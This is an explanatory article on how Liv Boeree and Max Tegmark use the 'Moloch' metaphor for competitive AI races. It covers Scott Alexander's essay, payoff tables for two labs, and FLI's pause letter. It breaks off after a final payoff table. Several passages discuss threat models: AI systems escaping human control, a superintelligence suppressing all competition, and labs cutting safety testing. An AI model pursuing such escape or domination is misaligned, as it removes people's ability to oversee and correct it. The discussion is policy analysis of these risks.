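# Liv Boeree, Max Tegmark and "Moloch" as an explanation of the AI race

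## What does "Moloch" mean in talk about AI?

In discussions of artificial intelligence, "Moloch" is a name for competition that leaves every competitor worse off. Each one gives up something valuable, such as time spent on safety, because the others might give it up first and pull ahead. Once they have all given it up, they have lost it without gaining an advantage. The demon Moloch is a metaphor for the incentives that drive this competition, usually those facing the companies and governments racing to build the most capable AI systems.

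The modern sense of "Moloch" comes from a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, as Splice Today's *The Many Faces of Moloch* notes. Liv Boeree and Max Tegmark then brought it to large audiences as an explanation of the AI race. Boeree, a former professional poker player who trained in astrophysics, makes videos and podcasts about game theory, technology and catastrophic risk. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit whose March 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models.

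### From the Bible to "Howl"

The word Moloch, or Molech, occurs eight times in the standard Hebrew text of the Bible, five of them in Leviticus, which forbids the Israelites to give their children to Moloch. Readers long took it for the name of a Canaanite god. In 1935 the scholar Otto Eissfeldt proposed that it was a term for a type of sacrifice, based on inscriptions in Punic, the language of Carthage. A growing number of scholars agree, though the question is still open. The familiar picture of a bull-headed idol with arms stretched over a fire is medieval and draws more on ancient reports about Carthage than on the Bible.

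By the nineteenth century, writers were using the name for any power that demanded a terrible sacrifice, such as war or the modern city. Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927) has a Moloch that consumes factory workers. The poet Allen Ginsberg, who counted the film as an influence, took peyote in San Francisco in October 1954 and saw a child-eating demon in the facade of a hotel. That vision became the second part of "Howl" (1956), where most lines use the name: "Moloch the vast stone of war! Moloch the stunned governments!" According to a remark reproduced in the Allen Ginsberg Project's *Moloch 2* (2011), Ginsberg also had in mind Lynd Ward's pictures of a lone artist dwarfed by Wall Street. His Moloch is a whole civilization, with prisons, banks and armies, that nobody in particular runs.

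Alexander took the figure from Ginsberg and centered it on a bargain in which people throw what they love most into the flames and receive power, above all victory in war. Boeree tells the legend the same way in *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all*, a 2023 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast. But none of the biblical passages mentions a military reward, so the bargain behind the modern metaphor is a later addition.

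### Alexander's argument

Alexander published "Meditations on Moloch" on 30 July 2014. LessWrong, a forum many of his readers use, has a page called *Eldritch Analogies* that groups the essay with other pieces that give impersonal forces the names of gods. One of these, an earlier piece by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes evolution as a blind idiot god.

Alexander begins the essay by asking who keeps things the way they are if everyone hates them. He imagines a country with two rules. Every citizen must spend eight hours a day giving themselves electric shocks, and if anyone breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it, all the others must unite to kill that person. Everybody, including the leaders, would like to stop, but the others would have to kill whoever stopped first. Ginsberg's answer to the question was "Moloch". Alexander keeps the name because treating the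 system as a person makes it obvious how unlike a person it is, with no plan and nobody to persuade.

Alexander then gives fourteen real examples. He calls the first ten multipolar traps, situations in which several competitors must each sacrifice something they value or lose out to those who do. In each, a competition rewards some quality, and a chance comes up to get more of it by giving up something else. Those who take the chance outcompete those who refuse. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but all of them are worse off, and the process can repeat with the next thing they value.

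The most detailed of these cases is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Alexander took it from his earlier polemic against libertarianism, and the figures are in *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), a repost of that piece on his blog, Slate Star Codex. Each farm earns $1,000 a month, but its waste lowers the earnings of every farm on the lake, including its own, by $1. With a thousand farms polluting, profits are zero. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each makes $700. Then a farmer named Steve switches his off. He makes $999 and the rest make $699. Others copy him. Once 400 filters are off, the polluters make $600, less than they made when everyone filtered, and the farmers who still filter make $300. Each farmer still gains by switching off, because it saves him $300 and costs him only $1. A voluntary pact does not help, since the first person to stay out of it gains the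 same $299. Alexander writes that the most profitable solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten anyone who does not filter.

In another case, nobody has to calculate anything. Rats arrive on an empty island full of food and spend their spare time making art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. One sect gives up art to spend longer scrounging, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation, until no rat on the island makes art. This can happen without any artistic rat changing its mind, because the artistic rats leave fewer descendants.

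Alexander argues that this is why decent people do not escape. A garment manufacturer may want to pay its workers more, and many of its rivals may want the same. But higher wages mean higher prices, and without an ironclad guarantee that no one will undercut it, the generous firm goes bankrupt and a less generous one takes its customers. Putting kinder people in charge changes little if their firms fail. Competitors who match one another's cuts to safety, quality or ethics in this way are in a race to the bottom. The phrase originally described governments that cut taxes and regulations to attract business, and Alexander extends it to all ten cases. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes such a race among AI companies: one shortens its safety testing to release a product sooner, the others feel pressure to follow, and all of them end up spending less on safety than they would prefer while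 their relative positions barely change.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, calls this too pessimistic. It argues that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that niceness could win if they were 95% selfish. The lake is a hard case for this argument. Steve's waste costs the other 999 farms a total of $999 a month. If being 95% selfish means valuing a neighbor's dollar at five cents, he counts this as a loss of about $50 and still switches off his filter to gain $299. He would have to value that dollar at about 30 cents to leave the filter on. A little kindness might well be enough to make the farmers accept a king, but that is different from doing without one.

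Alexander identifies four restraints that keep life from already being as grim as it is on the rats' island. When resources are plentiful, as he thinks they are now, creatures can survive while doing things that do not help them compete. Physical limits also help, because a starved and exhausted laborer produces little, however ruthless the master. Markets and elections partly reward giving people what they want, so a coffee plantation will lose buyers if its quality falls too far and pickers if its wages do. The last restraint, and the only one he regards as a good reason for hope, is coordination, meaning agreements with some way to enforce them. Governments, guilds, schools and circles of friends all provide this. But officials compete for votes and promotion, so the institutions that help others escape traps can also get caught in them.

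He argues that technology gradually removes all four. A robot that picks coffee needs no wages. Once machines do every job better and more cheaply than people, employers have no reason to hire people, who then have no income to spend as customers. Minds that run on computers could copy themselves almost instantly, which would use up any spare resources and remove the natural limit on reproduction. Coordination works only while the coordinators hold most of the force, and a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would hold more than all of them combined.

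From there, Alexander sees two bad endings. In Yudkowsky's, a superintelligence pursues some arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, and consumes everything else to reach it. In the economist Robin Hanson's, emulated human minds that can edit and copy themselves compete until they have removed whatever does not help them compete. Alexander's way out is also a superintelligence, because he thinks "only another god can kill Moloch." The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that machines able to design better machines might improve so quickly that one would end up far ahead of everything else. If that machine shared human values, it could permanently suppress all competition and let art, science and love go on.

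The essay hardly discusses a race among the people who build AI. Boeree and Tegmark applied the idea of Moloch to that race, but this use fits poorly with the essay's ending. If the first superintelligence settles everything, a lab that trusts its own values has a strong reason to hurry.

### Two labs, with numbers

The simplest trap is a two-player game called the prisoner's dilemma. The police press two prisoners to inform on each other. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither informed than if both did. The same structure fits two AI labs that can each race or be careful. The scores below represent everything a lab cares about, including profit and safety, and higher is better.

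| | Lab B is careful | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If Lab B is careful, Lab A gets 3 by being careful too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by racing. Racing gets A one more point whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both labs race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful.

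Goodwill has to be strong to change this. When a lab races, it gains 1 point and its rival loses 2, so it would hold back only if it cared more than half as much about its rival's score as about its own. A penalty of more than 1 point for racing works better, because it makes being careful the better choice whatever the other lab does.

Playing repeatedly can also help the players avoid the bad outcome. When Boeree introduces the dilemma, she specifies that the two play it only once. Labs that meet repeatedly could each stay careful as long as the other does, and race in every later round if the other races. A lab that races first then gains 1 point once and loses 1 point in every later round, which leaves it worse off if it values each round more than half as much as the one before.

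How far that applies to AI depends on whether there will be later rounds. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) contrasts ordinary competition, in which firms keep roughly proportional positions, with an AI race in which the first to reach advanced systems may capture whole markets or strategic dominance. A lab that expects to win so completely need not fear retaliation. The paper adds that nobody knows who will win, and concludes that even the current leaders should expect to lose from an uncoordinated race. That is a good reason for all the labs to want an agreement, but not for any single lab to slow down without one.

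The result also depends on the scores. A lone racer may lose control of what it builds, which is a reason to lower its score of 4. If that score falls below the one for mutual restraint, each side does best to hold back when the other does. This is close to the "trust dilemma" in Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025).

### Traps, commons and arms races

Boeree groups "tragedy of the commons", "arms race" and "coordination problem" under Moloch and treats them as near-synonyms, though their meanings only overlap.

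In a tragedy of the commons, such as the fish farms, people wear out something they share. Steve would switch off his filter even if he had no wish to earn more than his neighbors. The harm reaches the other farms through the water.

In an arms race, each side arms because its safety depends on its strength relative to the other side's, so whatever one gains the other loses. Alexander writes that large countries spend between 5% and 30% of their budgets on defense, even through long periods of peace, because a country that did not would risk invasion. If they all halved their forces together, the balance between them would stay the same and they could spend the money on other things.

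"Multipolar trap" is the wider term. Alexander's list includes the lake and the arms race, along with cases like the rats, or cancer cells that outgrow their neighbors, in which competitors vanish without anyone choosing the outcome. In each case, whoever refuses the sacrifice loses ground to someone who makes it.

The AI race has elements of each. Labs and states compete for position, as in an arms race. An AI system that escaped control would also harm people who had no part in building it, much as Steve's waste harms the farmers who filter theirs. And a lab that slows down may lose its investors and staff to a faster one, whatever its founders believe. The differences matter most for remedies, because a government can regulate a lake within its own borders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but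 that this is hard to do beyond the borders of a sovereign state. It warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival state.

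## What did Liv Boeree teach about Moloch and AI?

Boeree's first videos about Moloch were "Moloch: The Beauty Wars", about Instagram filters that alter people's faces in photographs, and "Moloch: The Media Wars", about clickbait in the news. She had released the first and was still making the second when she spoke to the podcaster Lex Fridman in August 2022. She told him that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything a person can, was potentially another example of Moloch.

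In 2023 Boeree turned to the AI race in earnest. The Future of Life Institute's *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* (2023), a podcast episode from 16 March, covers topics from beauty filters to the acceleration of AI. Two weeks later she opened her own podcast, Win-Win, with *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Moloch & Capitalism* (2023). Schmachtenberger is a founding member of the Consilience Project, which studies how the public makes sense of catastrophic risks. She took from him the phrase "generator function", for the idea that one process produces many different threats to civilization. Civilization Emerging's *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*, a page about the same conversation, calls Moloch "the bad guy of humanity's story". Boeree brought the argument to a general audience in *The Dark Side of Competition in AI* (2023), a TED talk posted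 on 9 November.

Later guests on Win-Win included Dan Hendrycks, whose paper "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" she recommends. In 2025 she interviewed Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence.

### Healthy and unhealthy competition

Boeree judges a competition by what it rewards. She considers it healthy if winning takes something that is also good for everyone, and calls it Moloch if misaligned incentives reward people for harming the group. Her healthy examples in the Clearer Thinking interview include the Olympics, which the whole world can enjoy even though medals are limited, and the search for the Higgs boson, in which rival teams at the CERN laboratory raced for the discovery and checked one another's results. Social media companies, by contrast,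 compete to hold people's attention for as long as possible. If they competed to teach people about difficult subjects, she says, the same drive for profit would do good.

Boeree admits that judging what is good for everyone takes moral philosophy. She also counts effects outside the game. Chess is zero-sum in the usual sense, because one player's win is the other's loss, but in Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition* she calls a game positive-sum if the players learn something or become better friends. She prefers the words "healthy" and "unhealthy" partly because they don't provoke game theorists.

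Boeree's example of beauty filters comes from her own life. While trying to build a following on Instagram, she noticed that her photographs got more likes when she used a filter that subtly adjusted her features. After seeing the filtered version, she no longer liked the original photograph or her natural face. Other influencers told her the filters made them feel terrible too. But they were competing for the same followers, and an influencer who only believes that the others use filters already has a reason to use one. Once they all do, nobody has an advantage, and their fans compare themselves with artificial faces.

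Boeree also uses the example of a concert crowd, including in *Liv Boeree*, a conversation with the cardiologist Eric Topol recorded after the TED talk. Everyone has a seat and a fair view of the stage. A few people near the front stand up to see better. Those behind them don't want to block anyone, but they have to stand to see, and the standing spreads to the back. Nobody ends up with a better view, and everyone's legs are tired. The music is too loud for people to agree to sit down together. Most of the crowd stood only to keep the view they already had, and an AI lab that would be content to stay level with its rivals may be in the same position.

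The two examples differ in how much choice they leave. A spectator who stays seated sees nothing, but Boeree stopped using filters, said so publicly, and told Clearer Thinking that she gained followers as a result. She accepts that some traps are harder to escape than others. She counts the Cold War among the hardest, since a country with 10 nuclear weapons facing a rival with 100 had to build more or leave its citizens exposed.

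### Why AI labs race

Her argument about AI depends on how hard it is to make the technology safe. If it were trivially easy to make powerful systems do what people want, she told Topol, more competition would be better, because the benefits would arrive sooner. She thinks it is not easy, and cites GPT-4, which OpenAI tested for six months before releasing it. Within three days of the release, users were getting it to do things OpenAI had not intended. The example slightly weakens her argument, though, because it also shows a company in the middle of a race spending half a year on tests.

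If safety is hard, competition leads to the race to the bottom described earlier, in which even a careful chief executive cuts safety testing for fear of a less careful rival. In the TED talk, Boeree says investors add to the pressure because they want returns soon, whatever the company's stated mission.

Boeree does not think the leaders of the AI race are all reluctant competitors. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said of Google, "I want people to know we made them dance." Boeree told Topol that the remark reminded her of herself in her early twenties, when she was learning to be ruthless at the poker table. That attitude suits a game with clear limits, in which everyone has chosen to play and outsiders come to little harm, but she does not want it in people building machines they may not be able to control.

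AI can also make other traps worse. Boeree said on Hear This Idea that any business whose profits come at society's expense will use AI to do more of what it already does, and gave methamphetamine dealers as an extreme case. The host, Fin Moorhouse, asked why ordinary companies, which also pursue profit single-mindedly, have not already ruined the world. She was not sure, but said that regulation and legal liability may have prevented it, and that large companies are also inefficient because people are slow and care about status. She doubts that these human limits would hold back a system made of many AI agents.

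### What feeds a trap

When discussing doping in the Olympics, Boeree listed five things that make a trap more likely: large rewards, low penalties, poor information, a lack of oversight and many people to coordinate.

Boeree says the rewards in AI are so big that companies put more of their resources into progress and less into safety. The penalties for neglecting safety are harder to see. A sprinter who fails a drug test can lose a medal, but a lab that cuts a month of testing may lose nothing. If its system later does damage, much of the harm falls on other people. Moorhouse pointed out that when one company leases an AI model to another, it can be unclear whom a victim should sue.

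Boeree uses a numerical example to explain the role of information. A runner faces 30 opponents and thinks each has only a 5% chance of doping. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one is doping is about 79%, so the runner may conclude that the race is already unfair. Similarly, AI labs cannot easily see how thoroughly their rivals test. But better information helps only competitors who would be careful if they knew the others were. In the two-lab game set out earlier, each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, so knowing the other's choice would not change its own.

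AI looks better than sport because it has fewer competitors. With five rivals instead of 30, and the same 5% suspicion of each, the chance that at least one is cutting corners is 23%. Five companies can also meet in one room. But Boeree worries that the number keeps growing. In her telling, DeepMind was alone in the race until OpenAI joined, followed by Anthropic and Meta.

Athletes still cheat at the Olympics even though there is a governing body, and rival AI labs in the United States and China are subject to even less authority.

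### Changing the rules or changing minds

Boeree sees two ways out of a trap. People can change the rules so that the harmful move no longer gives anyone an advantage, or the players can realize where they are heading and accept a small loss to avoid it.

Boeree favors regulation for AI. She told the Hear This Idea podcast that regulation has been "our best mechanism thus far" for limiting the damage from industries such as gambling and energy. But a rule has to cover all the competitors. If one social media company stopped trying to keep people scrolling, its users might leave for a company that hadn't. A rule for all the platforms would prevent that, but they would still compete with older media.

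Technology might help where rivals do not trust each other. Boeree is enthusiastic about zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts Clearer Thinking, mentioned a proposal to use related methods in disarmament, so a country could prove that an object was a real warhead without revealing its design. An AI lab has a similar problem if it wants to prove that it has tested a model without handing the model over.

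Greenberg also brought up Kickstarter, which collects pledged money only if enough people pledge. Labs could make a similar promise to hold back, which would bind none of them until all had signed. No lab could then gain by staying out while the others held back, but any lab could block the agreement by refusing to sign.

Boeree's examples of changed minds are weaker. She suggested that in many places people gave up slavery because they came to see it as wrong, though it cost them money. Greenberg replied that people in the United States were forced to give it up, and she agreed that this was change from above. Animal welfare is a better example, since she says social disapproval of cruelty came before the laws against it. She also thinks early human groups limited selfishness through gossip and expulsion, but expulsion is a severe penalty, so conscience was not the only restraint even there.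 She acknowledged her doubts in the same interview, calling both methods "equally impossible" for the news media, though she later described change from below as one of the most promising.

### Have people escaped before?

Her hope comes from traps that people have already escaped, and her main examples are agreements between governments.

The first is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Boeree notes that manufacturers found ways to make the same products without them. A company could therefore give up CFCs at fairly little expense and go on selling refrigerators. The protocol also restricts trade in the gases with countries that stay out. A similar agreement on AI would need a safer product that earns about as much, and a penalty for refusing to join.

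Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel, because each side built them out of fear of the other. Waite (2023), in the magazine feature *How to kill Moloch*, puts the peak at about 63,000 warheads in 1985, and Boeree says the number has fallen to around 12,000. The arms race had already lasted four decades by 1985, though, and much of the reduction came as the Cold War ended and the rivalry faded. Boeree told Hear This Idea that the 60,000 warheads of the peak were ten times the number needed to destroy the world. On that estimate, 12,000 is still twice the number needed. Arms control agreements don't always last, either. In 2019 the United States withdrew from the missile treaty that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987.

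Her third case is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, in which twelve countries reserved Antarctica for peaceful, scientific purposes. It has held ever since. But the continent is remote and extremely cold, and nobody was close to making a fortune from its minerals, so the signatories gave up little. They also acted before a race had begun, whereas AI companies are already racing.

Boeree adds that Argentina had reasons to build nuclear weapons and chose not to. She presents this as a country withdrawing from a competition at some risk to itself. But Argentina gave up the option together with Brazil, a neighbor with its own nuclear program, and the two set up joint inspections in 1991. Their agreement is a better precedent for AI than the lone withdrawal she describes, because each rival could check on the other.

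These cases show that governments can stop a race when they can check on one another and would lose little by stopping. They give much less reason to hope that governments could stop a race in which the winner might take everything, or in which the first serious accident might be too destructive to recover from.

### WinWin and the leaders of AI companies

After months of dressing up as Moloch for her videos, Boeree wondered what its opposite would be and invented a second god called WinWin. While Moloch cares only about winning the game it is playing, WinWin also likes games but knows when to compete and when to cooperate, and stops a contest that is getting out of hand. She describes WinWin as mischievous and playful, and compares it to the spirit of the Burning Man festival.

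Boeree acknowledges that WinWin is a character rather than a method for escaping a trap. She told Clearer Thinking that she didn't know enough to devise a mathematically rigorous solution and could only describe the attitude people need, and she called the result "hand-wavy". According to Waite, in her darker moments Boeree sometimes asks WinWin what to do, and finds that the question helps her imagine good futures as well as disasters.

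The TED talk is more practical. Boeree asks the leaders of AI companies to admit that their technology is dangerous and their incentives are destructive, and to be willing to give up some of their own success for the common good. She suggests they could compete over who has the strictest security or does the most alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. She credits some of them with making a start, citing OpenAI's promise to put 20% of its resources into alignment. However, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024.

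When Boeree posted the talk on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked for feedback, a commenter who works on AI alignment and game theory praised nearly all of it but called this part speculative. The commenter said leaders who refused to race might lose their jobs. The commenter argued that what matters is how free leaders are to refuse and what they would lose by refusing, so reformers should work on making a race to the top possible.

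Boeree's account supports the commenter. She told Topol that even perfectly enlightened leaders would be in the trap, yet in the talk she says that although smart regulation may help, the players have the most influence. Both can be true if leaders use their influence to ask for rules that bind every company. A chief executive risks much less by lobbying for such rules than by slowing down alone and losing ground.

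Boeree was still worried two years after the talk. She told Mills, Warner and colleagues (2025), in *The Scouts*, that AI was on a "lose-lose path", though she thought there was a narrow path to a good outcome.

### Does Moloch explain too much?

Greenberg asked Boeree whether Moloch was a source of many of the world's biggest problems. "I would say, arguably, it's *the* source," she replied, then mentioned climate change, deforestation, the AI race and the collapse of trust online. Because the idea covers so many problems, it may not explain much about any one of them.

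Boeree agreed with Greenberg that a serial killer who enjoys hurting people has nothing to do with Moloch, and she told Fridman that an asteroid strike doesn't either. She was unsure at first about violent ideologies, then said that ideas also compete, so a harmful one that spreads well might count. She has also widened the definition to include the selfish attitude of the few who start a race. Because it covers both bad systems and selfish people, the definition can fit almost any harm that involves rivals.

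Moloch is a more useful explanation if we also ask whether the harm would shrink if the competition stopped. Beauty filters pass this test, because the influencers Boeree spoke to wished that they could all give them up. Other cases are less clear. A power company with no rivals would still burn coal if coal were cheapest and other people suffered from the smoke. A rancher with no neighbors might still clear forest for cattle. Competition can make both problems worse, but they arise because someone profits while others bear the harm.

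Only some of her fears about AI are examples of Moloch by the same test. Labs cutting corners to stay ahead is a clear case. She also warned Topol that chatbots could help a terrorist make a pathogen. But a company with no competitors could still release such a chatbot, or build a system that nobody knew how to control. Ending the race would give researchers more time to work on these dangers but would not remove them.

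### Does it excuse the people who race?

Boeree's TED talk ends with the message "Don't hate the players, change the game." That is fair when people have as little choice as the concert crowd, since blaming the people in the tenth row for standing won't help anyone see. But the founder of an AI company might welcome the message as a way to blame Moloch for their own decisions.

Boeree told Hear This Idea that Moloch is not a real demon and has no agency. She uses a character because people remember stories and like a villain. She told Topol that the attitudes of the people building AI are half of the problem and that "we need to be tackling both". She knows and respects some of these leaders, and thinks others mostly want to win. She told Clearer Thinking that people in a trap should feel enough guilt to take responsibility for their actions, but not so much that they freeze.

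These replies answer most of the charge, but her history of the AI race could support more blame than she assigns. By her account, DeepMind was once the only company in it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each chose to enter, without quite the same pressure as the people in the concert story, who stand because those in front have blocked their view. A company already in the race may lose a lot by slowing down. Its founders had more choice when they joined, and they still choose whether to support or oppose rules that would let everyone slow down together.

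## How did Max Tegmark use Moloch to argue for a pause?

While Boeree was explaining why AI companies find it hard to slow down alone, Tegmark was helping to organize an open letter demanding that they all do so. He was president of the Future of Life Institute, which dated the letter 22 March 2023, six days after Boeree discussed Moloch on its podcast.

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include every important developer. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree to the pause quickly.

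During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. The rules would have to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue, including work to make existing models more accurate and easier to understand. The letter also asked for measures that would outlast the pause, such as new regulators, tracking of large concentrations of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI.

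The letter called for a pause because of an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could understand or reliably control. It warned of mass propaganda, lost jobs and the loss of human control over civilization, and said unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. It also cited OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast their computing power grew. The signatories wrote that this point had arrived.

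By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Elon Musk. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, signed too, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. The Future of Life Institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) that people had maliciously added some false names to the early list after the letter leaked.

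The letter does not mention Moloch, but it describes a race that the competitors cannot control. It proposes a rule that covers everyone, with a government to enforce it if the competitors won't agree, which is what Alexander's fish farmers needed.

### When Tegmark took up the name

Tegmark was using the name "Moloch" by 13 April 2023, when Lex Fridman released a long interview with him about the letter. The Lex Fridman Podcast page for the episode lists Alexander's essay among the works mentioned.

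Miessler (2021) is not good evidence that Tegmark used the name Moloch before 2023. Under the heading "August 2021", the blog post defines Moloch, applies it to the race to AGI and credits a recent Fridman interview with Tegmark. But Fridman's only interview with Tegmark that year, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Max Tegmark*, dates from January and never mentions Moloch. The post fits the 2023 conversation much better, so the heading is probably wrong.

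Tegmark already had much of the argument in the January 2021 interview. He said that people create companies because companies are useful, but that a company that exists to make a profit has a reason to get around the institutions that restrain it. His example was the railroads of the late 1800s, some of which had bigger budgets than the state of Massachusetts. He thought that asking whether corporations were good or evil was a mistake, and that people should give them better incentives.

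At the time, Tegmark told Fridman, "We should not try to slow down the technology," and called for much more spending on safety research instead. He thought AGI might be decades away. By 2023 he believed that AI had advanced faster than he had expected, while safety research and policy had moved more slowly. His view of incentives had hardly changed, but he thought there was much less time to fix them.

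### Why no company could stop alone

In the 2023 interview, as Video Highlight's *Max Tegmark* summarizes it, Tegmark described Moloch as a monster from game theory that sets people against one another in a race to the bottom. His examples included overfishing and Boeree's example of beauty filters. He thought the heads of the leading AI companies were mostly idealistic people caught in such a race, and that shareholders could replace any of them who slowed down.

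He explained this more bluntly in a September 2023 interview that AIPressRoom reposted. He said that for any of these leaders, pausing alone would be "a disaster for their company", because competitors would overtake it and someone unwilling to pause would replace them as chief executive. This resembles Alexander's island of rats, because the company can lose its caution without the cautious executive changing their mind.

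Tegmark therefore thought an executive who wanted to slow down could point to public pressure when shareholders objected. If all the companies felt that pressure equally, none would lose customers to the others. However, the letter could not penalize a company that ignored it. Like any penalty in the two-lab game, public disapproval works only if a lab loses more from it than it gains by racing.

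Musk's behavior shows how weak the pressure was. He signed the letter and then set up his own AI company. Tegmark said that Musk obviously wanted a pause, but that without one "he feels he has to also stay in the game." That may be true, but anyone who wanted to build AI could give the same excuse. It is also a better excuse for staying in the race than for starting a new company.

### "The same villain"

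Tegmark applied the idea beyond the rivalry between labs, telling Fridman that an economy that optimizes only profit and an AI that optimizes a single goal have "the same villain". He cited a colleague's mathematical proof that if a system keeps optimizing one goal, it eventually makes things worse. At first, pursuing the goal may help people because it is close to what they want. But resources are limited, and sooner or later the system can make further progress only by taking resources from everything the goal leaves out.

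Social media was his main example. In 2021 he said that technology companies had used machine learning to keep people watching advertisements, and that the algorithms found anger and resentment worked best. The companies had not set out to divide anyone. In 2023 he added, as Boeree does, that a less manipulative company would lose out to its rivals.

Tegmark feared that AI was being developed "by humanity for Moloch", meaning that people do the work but competition determines what they build.

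The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2023), in *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse*, complained that Tegmark would not discuss capitalism and fell back on a "folkloric notion of Moloch". That is unfair, since Tegmark did discuss capitalism in the interview. The definition of Moloch that Carrigan quotes also appears in Miessler's post, where Miessler offers it as his own attempt. But the complaint is partly right. Shareholders can replace a cautious chief executive because of who owns the company and what the law lets owners do. People can change both, and talk of a monster may distract from that.

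Calling both problems Moloch also hides the fact that an AI with no rivals could still pursue a badly chosen goal. A pause might help anyway, because it would relieve the pressure to hurry and give researchers time to work on the goals.

### Why six months?

The most common objection to a pause was that China would use it to catch up. Tegmark told Fridman that the institute had chosen a six-month pause with this objection in mind, because the American lead was too large for China to close in that time.

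This answers the objection, but six months is very little time to write rules that put a system's safety beyond reasonable doubt, set up auditors and persuade every lab to accept them. The signatories called for a pause of "at least" six months, so they may have expected to need longer. But the objection about China matters more as a pause gets longer.

Tegmark also had an answer that did not depend on the length of the pause. He argued that the Chinese government has its own reasons to prevent an AI that nobody can control, and noted that it had jailed a scientist whose experiments on human embryos it considered too risky. In Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, he called the problem of China "overhyped" and said that lobbyists used it to block regulation. He said that the Communist Party wants to stay in power and that a Chinese company with a superintelligence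 could overthrow it. He proposed that each government first gain control over its own developers and then negotiate with the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did about nuclear war.

This gives each government a reason to restrain its own companies, but not necessarily to restrain itself. A party that fears a private superintelligence might still want one under its own control, especially if it thinks a rival state is building one.

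### From a pause to a prohibition

Six months later, no pause had happened, and Tegmark told Albergotti he had never expected an immediate one. He said his main goal had been to make people feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down, which many had avoided for fear of looking like scaremongers. He was "overwhelmed" by the letter's success at this, and pointed to Senate hearings and a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. It is hard to know how much the letter contributed to these developments, since ChatGPT had also made AI a political subject.

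By then Tegmark was asking for laws. He wanted an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, which makes companies show that a drug is safe before they sell it. Albergotti objected that a dangerous AI would already exist by the time anyone could test it. Tegmark replied that governments regulate research on dangerous viruses long before there is anything to sell. He also suggested that sellers of AI chips should have to know who their big customers are, and that AI companies should be liable for the harm they cause.

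In October 2025 the institute went further and published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. The podcast Cognitive Revolution carried a debate, *Superintelligence*, between Tegmark, who defended a ban, and the policy writer Dean Ball. They also discussed liability, regulation and the danger of one country banning the technology alone.

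The 2023 pause could have ended after six months regardless of what the labs had learned. A prohibition of this kind ends only when developers have made their case, so nobody has to set its length in advance. It also covers only superintelligence, rather than every model more powerful than GPT-4. But a country that joined would need to trust its rivals for as long as the ban lasted.

Neither the 2025 statement nor the interview with Albergotti mentions Moloch. The argument for acting together can be made without the name. By 2026, even OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed a statement, described in *Pacing the Frontier*, that acknowledged the pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone.

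### Who would start a suicide race?

Tegmark's best-known phrase from the Fridman interview is "suicide race", his term for the contest to build AI, which he used in place of "arms race". Someone can win an arms race, but whoever first builds an AI that nobody can control loses along with everyone else.

Taken literally, this does not fit the usual account of Moloch. In a trap, the first to stop cooperating gains something, as Steve gains $299 a month by switching off his filter. If racing were certain to destroy everyone, a lab that raced alone would gain nothing, and a lab that believed this would have no reason to start.

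The two ideas fit together better if disaster is only a possibility. Suppose that in the two-lab game there is a chance *p* that racing ends in disaster, whether one lab races or both do, and that a disaster gives both labs 0. A lab that races alone now expects 4(1 − *p*) instead of 4. It still gets 3 if both are careful. Racing alone is therefore worse than mutual care once *p* is above one in four. With *p* at 40%, the expected scores are:

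| | Lab B is careful | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0.6, B gets 2.4 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 2.4, B gets 0.6 | A gets 1.2, B gets 1.2 |

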